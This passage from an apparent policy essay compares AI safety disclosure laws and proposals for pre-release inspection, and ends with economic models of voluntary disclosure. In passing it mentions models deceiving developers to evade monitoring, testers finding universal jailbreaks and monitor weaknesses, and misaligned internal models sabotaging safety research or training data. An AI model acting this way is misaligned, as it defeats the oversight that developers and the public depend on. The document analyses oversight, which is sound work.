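- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- Actual harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- A developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if someone dies or is hurt as a result
- Use by the model of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

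Most events qualify for reporting only if they cause serious physical harm. Suppose that a model breaks into a hospital's database during a test and copies patient records, but nobody is hurt. The incident does not involve model weights, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer may have lost control of the model, but that counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if the model deceived its own developer to get around controls and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the database was unsecured and the model simply entered it, the company would probably not have to report the incident.

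The same gap applies to theft. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of a leading model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was injured. Under the version of the bill that the Carnegie Endowment described in July 2025, unauthorised access to the weights was enough to require a report. Later amendments limited some categories to incidents that caused harm. The Assembly committee attributes this and several other changes to opponents' concerns.

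SB 53 leaves out most near misses, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from evidence. If the purpose is to learn about risks before a disaster, near misses are some of the most useful things to collect.

It is also unclear when the 15 days start. They run from when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the law doesn't define "discovers", according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers. If an engineer notices strange logs on Monday and the legal team decides three weeks later that they show a critical safety incident, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on the later date.

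### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about compliance with their frameworks. Statements are exempt only if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law.

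The ban on false or misleading statements may matter more than the duty to publish. It covers blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents. Unlike consumer-protection law, it doesn't require an explanation of how a statement deceived consumers.

Since nobody outside the company routinely checks its statements, employees are most likely to notice a false one. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The protection doesn't cover talking to journalists.

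An employee who sues must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on their reports. Every quarter, they must share the reports with directors and officers, except anyone accused in them.

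The California Report noted that ordinary whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. An employee who reports the breach may therefore be unprotected. SB 53 largely solves this problem for large developers by legally requiring them to follow their safety frameworks.

The main weakness of California's AI whistleblower protections is the number of people they leave out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Contractors, including outside testers and auditors, lost their protection, according to the Assembly committee. Employees whose jobs aren't about these risks lost it too, such as a product engineer who sees a falsified test. Employees who were left out can still rely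 on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation.

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is trivial for the biggest developers. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release. Private citizens cannot sue over non-compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), although employees can sue over retaliation.

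Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these provisions as creating a continuous feedback loop to regulators and a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The first description is fair, but the second goes too far because SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, not to meet a general standard of care.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) originally differed from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it close to SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois built on both. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, by contrast, is voluntary, but it explains how companies can meet duties that the EU AI Act imposes on them whether or not they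 sign.

The table draws on the statute for California, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) for New York, the Senate-passed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for Illinois, and CSIS for the EU Code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois law | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | AI Office can enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 |
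| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
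| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Outside checks | Company discloses how far it used them | Same | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Covered by a separate EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

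National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the Illinois law's duties begin only in 2028. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours starts earlier, on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which is a clearer standard than California's "discover".

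New York and Illinois set much shorter reporting deadlines than California, but all three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same way. The hospital break-in would probably fall outside all three definitions and go unreported.

The EU's longer list includes serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, so the hospital case would be much more likely to qualify. It might still not qualify, however. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the duty depends on how regulators read a single definition, and favours a reading based on the law's purpose.

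The EU also covers more models. According to CSIS, Epoch was tracking three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

Illinois's law differs most from other states' laws in its audit requirement. The auditor can see unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Accord does not require publication, so the public may not see reports from the companies' voluntary audits. The trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

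The three state laws are similar enough that a developer can use largely the same framework and release report in each state, which partly addresses the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules. WTOP News reports that lawmakers estimate the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, which would make their common rules close to a national standard. Congress or the courts could still displace these rules.

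### Trade secrets and security

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another industry group raised a similar concern in a joint letter that the Assembly committee reproduced. They objected even to having to explain redactions and wanted confidential information exempted outright.

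The law requires summaries, and companies can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from them. Companies should have to explain what they remove, if only briefly, because otherwise a reader couldn't tell whether a page was withheld to protect a secret or never existed. The more serious problem is that nobody regularly checks whether redactions are necessary, so a company could call an embarrassing result a trade secret and might get away with hiding it. This would be riskier if an auditor could read the original, as in Illinois.

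The same letter warned that criminals or foreign governments might target the reports held by the Office of Emergency Services. It cited the California Report, which recommends being careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities and giving advance notice to those who can fix them. That passage supports the industry groups less than they suggest, because it concerns wider disclosure of specific flaws, while SB 53 requires a confidential summary. The worry is still reasonable, since one state office will hold sensitive information from several leading developers, and the law requires it to take "all necessary precautions" without specifying any. Keeping technical details out of the summaries would limit the damage from a leak, but the state would learn less.

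### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Voluntary disclosure avoids the limit on compelled speech.

Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to state plain facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee terms to mention that clients might still owe costs. Courts are less tolerant when a law makes a company take a position on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

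SB 53 has elements of both. A release date, a test score and the time of an incident are facts about a product, and the state has an obvious safety reason to ask for them. The framework is more open to challenge, because the company must explain how it identifies catastrophic risk, and experts disagree about how likely such risks are. California can reply that each company chooses its own definitions and that the law doesn't require anyone to call a model dangerous. That is a good reply, but the freedom that helps protect the law in court also makes the reports hard to compare.

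### Small firms and paperwork

Critics object to the treatment of small companies for opposite reasons. R Street Institute worries about heavy compliance burdens. The industry groups complained in their letter that SB 53 requires too little of smaller developers, which can also build dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The burden on small companies looks manageable, because few can afford to train a model above the threshold, and those that do only have to publish a notice that would fit on a page and report critical incidents. The second complaint, that the law exempts capable developers with lower revenue, is stronger. The California Report supports it, cautioning against ordinary measures of company size because they can miss important developers. Under SB 53, a company with revenue of $400 million could release a model as capable as OpenAI's and publish no safety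 test results. The law's findings acknowledge that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The industry groups also argued that $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, that companies may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that they should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The penalty depends on severity and a developer can amend its report later, which largely answers the first two points. A correction period would make sense for a missing web link or a late annual review, but for a false statement or an unreported incident it would remove much of the reason to comply on time, since a company could wait until the attorney general noticed and then file.

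## The case that disclosure is not enough without inspection and the power to stop a release

Critics who want more than disclosure start from the fact that a company can fully comply with SB 53, believe everything it publishes, and still be wrong about its own model. Information reduces risk only if someone can check it, understand it and act on it, and a duty to publish doesn't guarantee any of these.

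Suppose again that a model can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. This time the developer's engineers add a filter that refuses such requests, and its managers honestly conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, but a patient attacker could get around the filter in an afternoon. Under SB 53, the company would publish a sincere summary on the day it released the model with the faulty filter.

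Outside testers have found faults in AI companies' safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and US government testers access to unreleased versions of their filters. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard on almost any topic. The companies then strengthened the filters. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The companies cooperated with all these testers, so these cases support inspection but don't show that it must be compulsory. A legal right to inspect would matter when a company did not want to give inspectors access.

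### Why published information often changes little

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways disclosure rules fall short. The paper covers rules on training data, not on safety tests. One of its main examples is AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train their generative models.

A law may require disclosures that don't serve its purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their data include personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used her medical records learns almost nothing from a "yes". She would need to search the data, which no current policy lets her do.

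A law may also go unenforced. Shen and colleagues found poor enforcement of nutrition labeling, which advocates often cite as the model for AI disclosure. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency nevertheless abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that lists copyrighted books may be sued for much more than that, so breaking the disclosure law can be cheaper than complying.

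Finally, accurate information may not change anyone's behaviour. If every capable model is trained on the same scraped web pages, a customer who objects to the scraping has no better product to switch to.

Not all of this carries over to safety reports. A tester with access to a model can rerun a biological-weapons evaluation, but it is extremely hard to work out from a finished model what its training data contained. But the lack of consumer choice may matter even more for safety. People who die in an epidemic may never have used the model that helped cause it, so they could not have protected themselves by reading its system card and choosing another product. Somebody else has to act on the information for them. Bommasani and colleagues argue similarly in the California Report that wearing a seat belt protects the wearer, but individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

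Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar criticism of SB 53 in November 2025, calling the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It objected that the law lacks routine checks and minimum standards, that no agency can respond to an emergency, and that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under the law to reduce it. The company must withdraw the model only if its own framework promises to do so.

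ARI also proposes letting an agency revise the details of a law, including which models it covers and which incidents companies must report. Opponents of regulation say that AI will outpace any law, and ARI agrees that Congress would take years to amend one. ARI pointed to New York's RAISE Act as a stronger template because the original version, before the March 2026 amendment, prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

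### Transparency washing

Some critics suspect that companies like disclosure laws because the laws require so little. Transparency washing means publishing information, or accepting a duty to publish it, in a way that looks like accountability but leaves conduct unchanged. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who argues that transparency washing benefits large technology companies by creating an illusion of substantive change.

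The California Report's comparison with tobacco companies includes an example of inadequate disclosure. From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this single line instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. The warning was true, but the companies withheld their own research on the harm smoking caused.

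It is hard to prove or disprove that a particular AI company publishes safety reports to look more responsible than it is. Critics can say this of any company that publishes a lot, and they can accuse one that publishes little of hiding something. Reading the reports more closely won't settle the question, because a frank report can look much the same to outsiders as one with little substance.

Bommasani and colleagues reply that "transparency alone is insufficient", so they want to "trust but verify". They want companies to reveal how much time and access outside evaluators had, who paid them, and whether they could speak freely. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models uninvited, since companies' terms of service often prohibit such work. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for this protection in March 2024.

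This would help the public tell real openness from washing, but it would not settle what happens when an evaluator finds the faulty filter and the company still wants to launch.

### An agency that could block a release

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, defends Anthropic's support in 2025 for disclosure laws on the grounds that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so a more detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. By June 2026, when the essay appeared, he thought the risks had arrived, citing Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities. He now wants the government to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests.

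Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) outlines rules that would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. At least one independent evaluator would read the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models, question the company and publish a review. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

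An evaluator with this access would have a good chance of finding the faulty filter. If the evaluator concluded that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, the agency could seek fines or bar the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. It could also act if reports were missing or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access.

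Anthropic presents the enforcement powers as options, and one option would considerably narrow the power to block a release, because the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. If the evaluator missed the faulty filter and a government scientist found it a week later, the agency might have no grounds to intervene.

The timing is also looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests, since an airliner must be certified before it can carry passengers. Anthropic's framework calls for risk reports every six months and a system card at release, but it does not clearly require the evaluator to finish before launch. As written, the agency might catch the biological model only after people had started using it. For an open-weight model that would be too late, because no order can recall copies people have already downloaded.

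OpenAI's blueprint, also from June 2026, would require inspection before release but would not give the inspector the power to block it. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. The Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, would have to evaluate a frontier model before launch. If it found the faulty filter, it could warn the developer, but the developer could still release the model. The developer could also release it if CAISI missed its deadline. A written warning would make the fault riskier to ignore, because victims could use it in court, and the blueprint does call for liability for severe harms. But Khan notes that the blueprint includes liability only as a single principle and leaves someone else to write a workable standard.

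### Google's self-certification

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board. The FARO could pay market salaries, and staff with security clearances could work with classified information.

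FARO would start without technical standards of its own. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its published framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Once a year, an audit firm would use a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, to check whether the developer had followed the framework. The developer could respond to problems before the auditor finalised the report, which would go confidentially to FARO. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's head of global affairs, Walker (2026), calls the audits "voluntary".

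In the biological case, the managers could sign the attestation in good faith, and nobody at FARO or the audit firm would try to break the filter. Government testers might try, because Google also supports giving them early access under the June executive order, but a developer can decline to provide it. Google has a fair reason for starting this way, since an auditor cannot test a model against a standard that doesn't exist. FARO could later require auditors to examine the models themselves, but until then the public would mostly have to trust the developer, as it does now.

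*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) classifies Google's plan as certification rather than a discretionary government power to block releases. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a firmer plan. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing the model in the United States.

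### Self-regulation with a supervisor

Google and Hassabis both borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. These firms must join FINRA to trade securities, and their fees fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or ban them from the business. It is called a supervised self-regulatory organisation because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve its rules. The Accord's auditors, by contrast, have no power to punish the companies that hire them.

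In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Thomas (2026) argues for a similar body for AI. Its main advantage is that it would bind every frontier developer at once, so no company would lose customers by testing more carefully than its rivals. Under the proposal, Congress would also exempt the companies' cooperation from antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on such bodies, calls the main legal constraint on private governance.

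Thomas works through a case much like the one above, in which a model scores above a set threshold on a biological-risk test. The developer must then submit the results of further specified tests before release. If those results are inadequate, it must improve the safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that launches anyway faces suspension of the model and fines with the force of federal law. If the industry body fails to act, the supervising agency could sue to suspend the model.

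In this April version, the developer still supplies the test results, so it might report in good faith that its filter works even if it doesn't. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would close much of this gap by having the body's own enforcement staff run the tests. A developer could dispute the staff's findings before the board, then the supervising agency, then a federal court.

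Nguyen and colleagues are wary of industry funding, which they compare to the fees credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose securities they rated. Those agencies lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues want the work of defining "safe" to be funded from outside the industry. Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the board and fund the body through a levy on computing providers, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. He accepts that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members concentrates influence more than FINRA, which has over 3,000, but thinks a dozen are easier to watch.

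The table compares the three plans, using the July version of Thomas's.

| | Federal agency | FARO at the start | Supervised self-regulatory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model? | An independent evaluator, perhaps later the government | The developer; an audit firm reviews documents once a year | The body's own staff |
| Who can stop a release? | The agency, possibly only through a court | No stated power | The body, with a government agency behind it |
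| Who sees the findings? | The public, through the evaluator's review | FARO | Not settled |
| Who pays? | Not settled; pooled or public funds are options | The industry | Computing providers, through a levy |
| Are models used only inside the company covered? | Yes, in six-monthly reports, if substantially riskier than public ones | No attestation until release | Yes, they must pass the tests |

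### Models that never leave the company

A rule that applies at release does not cover a model that only the developer's staff use, and such a model can still do harm. Developers use their models to write code, generate training data and help build the next generation of models. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could skew safety research, hide vulnerabilities in code or corrupt the data that later models learn from. An internal model could also be stolen before the public knew it existed.

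SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of this risk, but it doesn't specify what information about the models those summaries must contain. Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap. They propose disclosures on the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and suggest that companies start with four items:

- Which worrying behaviours they watch for, and how they plan to respond
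- How far internal models exceed public ones in relevant areas, such as hacking
- What safeguards apply to internal use
- What share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a high-level summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would receive the sensitive details. Publishing some of those details could do damage. If rivals learned that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, they might do the same. A company might also avoid examining its own practices too closely if it had to publish whatever it found.

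Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. This seems optimistic, since a record deters dishonesty only if someone may eventually compare it with the facts, and few outsiders see internal models. METR has examined some of these models, including Anthropic's, but only with the companies' agreement.

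Giving a regulator power over internal models would be a much bigger step than letting it block a product. Under Thomas's plan, a company would need to pass safety tests before its own engineers could use a model for their work. Bommasani and colleagues offer a precedent from biosecurity, where rules govern laboratory research even if nothing reaches the public. However, a laboratory can usually say when an experiment starts, while a developer may train, use and modify a model continuously. A regulator would therefore first have to decide when internal use begins.

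### Who would hold the power

An official who can block a model's release can also use that power to punish the developer or favour a rival. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so making the regulator formally independent would offer little protection.

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show that the danger is real. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. But the government did this without a new licensing law. Officials can therefore block models even if lawmakers refuse to create a formal power to do so, and they then have to improvise the grounds.

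Anthropic suggests several limits. The agency might have to persuade a court, act only on listed violations, and hold equally capable models to the same standard. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary restriction before going to court, but it would lapse unless a judge upheld it. Thomas relies more on the industry body's board, whose members would serve terms of more than four years and whom the president could not dismiss.

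In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries more about leaving the power with the companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Self-policing is a more serious problem for FARO and a FINRA-style body than for a federal agency, since developers would help govern the first two.

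### Expertise, delay and the largest companies

An inspector with the power to block a release needs to know what a dangerous result looks like. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, and Nguyen and colleagues add that models keep changing after they pass a certification test. Qualified staff are also scarce. Thomas puts the pay of a suitable engineer at about $1 million a year, far more than Congress normally lets a civil servant earn.

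These are good reasons to begin with a narrow power. Government testers have already broken companies' filters, so they could do the same for the biological model, but a judgement about loss of control would be much less reliable. A lack of staff doesn't necessarily favour a private body either. Khan thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. She is more worried that Congress could displace state laws before the federal tests work, which could leave developers facing neither.

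False alarms would also do more harm if they could stop a release, because a mistaken block could keep a useful model from the public for months, while a mistaken warning in a system card does limited damage. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (The Blaze, 2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director, over fears of fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive. OpenAI's deadline would limit such delays, but it would also let models through whenever CAISI was short of staff.

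Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some delay is desirable because it gives safety work time to keep up. Someone who shares his estimate of the danger will see a month's delay as partly a benefit, while someone who shares Zuckerberg's view of the race with China will see it as almost entirely a loss. The design of the regulator cannot resolve that disagreement.

The remaining objection is that the rules would benefit large companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, while startups would find it harder to qualify. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance would add little. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most startups, but they would also exempt a small company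 that built a dangerous model cheaply.

Companies may gain a bigger advantage from writing the standards. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, a critique of FARO in Tech Policy Press, argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Khan finds the same tendency in OpenAI's blueprint, which confines "safety" to catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. She considers the narrow focus defensible, because catastrophes would do the most harm, but also convenient for the companies, because the omitted harms drive most AI regulation and its continuing costs.

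## Will a company reveal bad news unprompted? Theory and other industries

Supporters of self-regulation expect a company with a reputation to protect to publish its bad test results along with its good ones. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic feared that competition would push companies to withhold bad results. Economists have studied the same disagreement since 1981, mostly with sellers and investors in mind. Their answer depends on whether outsiders can tell what a company knows.

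### Why silence can be costly

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know that the seller has counted the apples and cannot lie about the number. If the label is blank, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

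The same reasoning applies to AI models if we score their safety from 0 to 100 and assume that customers pay more for a safer one. At first, customers treat a silent company as if it had the average score, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing its score. The companies still silent average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average drops to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only the worst company has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

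Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that any missing data is very unfavourable, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it.

Grossman was interested in laws that force sellers to disclose. On his argument, such a law adds nothing if sellers already can't get away with lying. SB 53's ban on false statements would then be enough, and its duty to publish would be redundant. The result doesn't depend on reputation either, because it holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again. This is the best theoretical support that defenders of voluntary disclosure have, but it requires four conditions:

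- Publishing costs nothing.
- Companies tell the truth, because outsiders can cheaply check what they say or the law punishes lies.
- Outsiders know that the company has the information.
- Outsiders care about the information, so a company loses something when they assume the worst.

Publishing a safety result usually has a drawback, since rivals or attackers may learn from it. Suppose every company has tested its model, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the drawback of publishing is equivalent to losing 10 points. Companies that score below 20 then stay silent. Their average score is 10, so outsiders rate a silent company at 10, and a company at 20 would end up with the same 10 if it published. So even a moderate drawback can hide the worst fifth of the results.

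Some claims about AI models are also hard to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Outsiders can check a test score if they can reproduce it, but a statement that a model's safeguards are robust is more like the doctor's claim.

Grossman proposes a warranty for such cases. If a seller won't promise full compensation when the product fails, buyers can infer that he expects it to fail often. An AI company could likewise promise to pay for harm its model causes. This might work for a coding agent that deletes a customer's files, but an epidemic could cost far more than any company can pay.

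The condition that outsiders must care often fails for catastrophic risks, because the people in danger may not be the developer's customers. The developer then loses no sales by staying silent, even if every customer suspects the worst. Some dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, are also selling points, so a developer may willingly report them while keeping quiet about a faulty filter.

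### When the company may not know

Milgrom assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and acknowledges that this assumption is extreme. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information when disclosing it would not hurt their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the managers have the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives as a witness remain unclear years later. His listeners had to judge what he knew as well as what had happened.

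In a worked example, safety scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, but only a share λ of companies has tested its model. The others don't know their scores, so they have nothing to publish. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that never tested from one that is hiding a result, so they value every silent company at the average of all silent companies.

Tested companies publish if their score is above some cutoff c. The silent companies are then a mixture:

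- Untested companies make up a share 1−λ of all companies and average 50.
- Tested companies below the cutoff make up a share λc/100 and average c/2.

A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent. The cutoff must therefore equal the average of the silent companies:

c = [50(1−λ) + (λc/100)(c/2)] / [(1−λ) + λc/100]

Multiplying out gives λc² + 200(1−λ)c − 10,000(1−λ) = 0, and the positive solution is:

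c = 100√(1−λ) / (1+√(1−λ))

| Share of companies that have tested (λ) | Cutoff | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10% | 90% |

When half the companies have tested their models, a company that knows its model scores 5 can stay silent, and outsiders will value it at 41. This hurts the untested companies, which outsiders also value at 41 even though they average 50. When 90% have tested, most silent companies are hiding low scores, yet about a quarter of the tested companies still do better by hiding theirs. The cutoff below which companies hide their scores reaches zero only when every company has tested and everyone knows it.

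Bad news from another source can lead a company to publish results it had withheld. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) consider what happens when investors learn bad news independently. Managers may then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors fear, which also reveals that they had been withholding it. In the example with λ at 0.5, suppose an outside researcher shows that none of the models can score above 60. The cutoff falls from 41 to about 25, so a company that had withheld a score of 30 now publishes it. Independent testing can therefore increase voluntary disclosure as well as produce its own findings.

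### Why a duty to test differs from a duty to publish

If a law required every company to test its model, and everyone knew that companies complied, λ would be 1. If the other conditions also held, unravelling would start again, and companies would publish their results even without a duty to publish.

Requiring companies to publish any test results they have would stop them from hiding bad ones, but it wouldn't make them run tests and could even discourage testing. With λ at 0.5 and voluntary publication, outsiders value an untested company at 41. They value a tested company at about 59 on average, because it publishes a good score and hides a bad one. Testing is therefore worth about 17 points. If tested companies must publish every score, outsiders value them at 50 on average. They also value untested companies at 50, because they no longer suspect them of hiding a bad score. Testing then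 brings no advantage on average, so a company that finds it expensive might skip it.

The example leaves out the best reason to test, which is to find and fix problems. A responsible developer would test even without a commercial advantage. But the calculation shows why lawmakers who want better information should be careful about requiring publication alone.

SB 53 combines the two duties in part, since a large developer must run the tests it promises in its own framework. If the framework promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, but not whether it can deceive its monitors, outsiders might be sure that the company ran the first test and have no idea whether it ran the second. In the terms of the example, λ is close to 1 for the first test and unknown for the second. A law that named the required tests would fix this, though it would need frequent updates.

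Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable findings, up to the number the buyer can absorb. The buyer assumes that the missing findings are no better than the worst one shown, but can't tell whether they are slightly worse or terrible. Someone with time to read ten of the sixty results in a system card faces a similar problem if the developer picks which ten to highlight. A short list of tests chosen by an outsider would help that reader more than a longer card.

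### Volunteering to keep a law away

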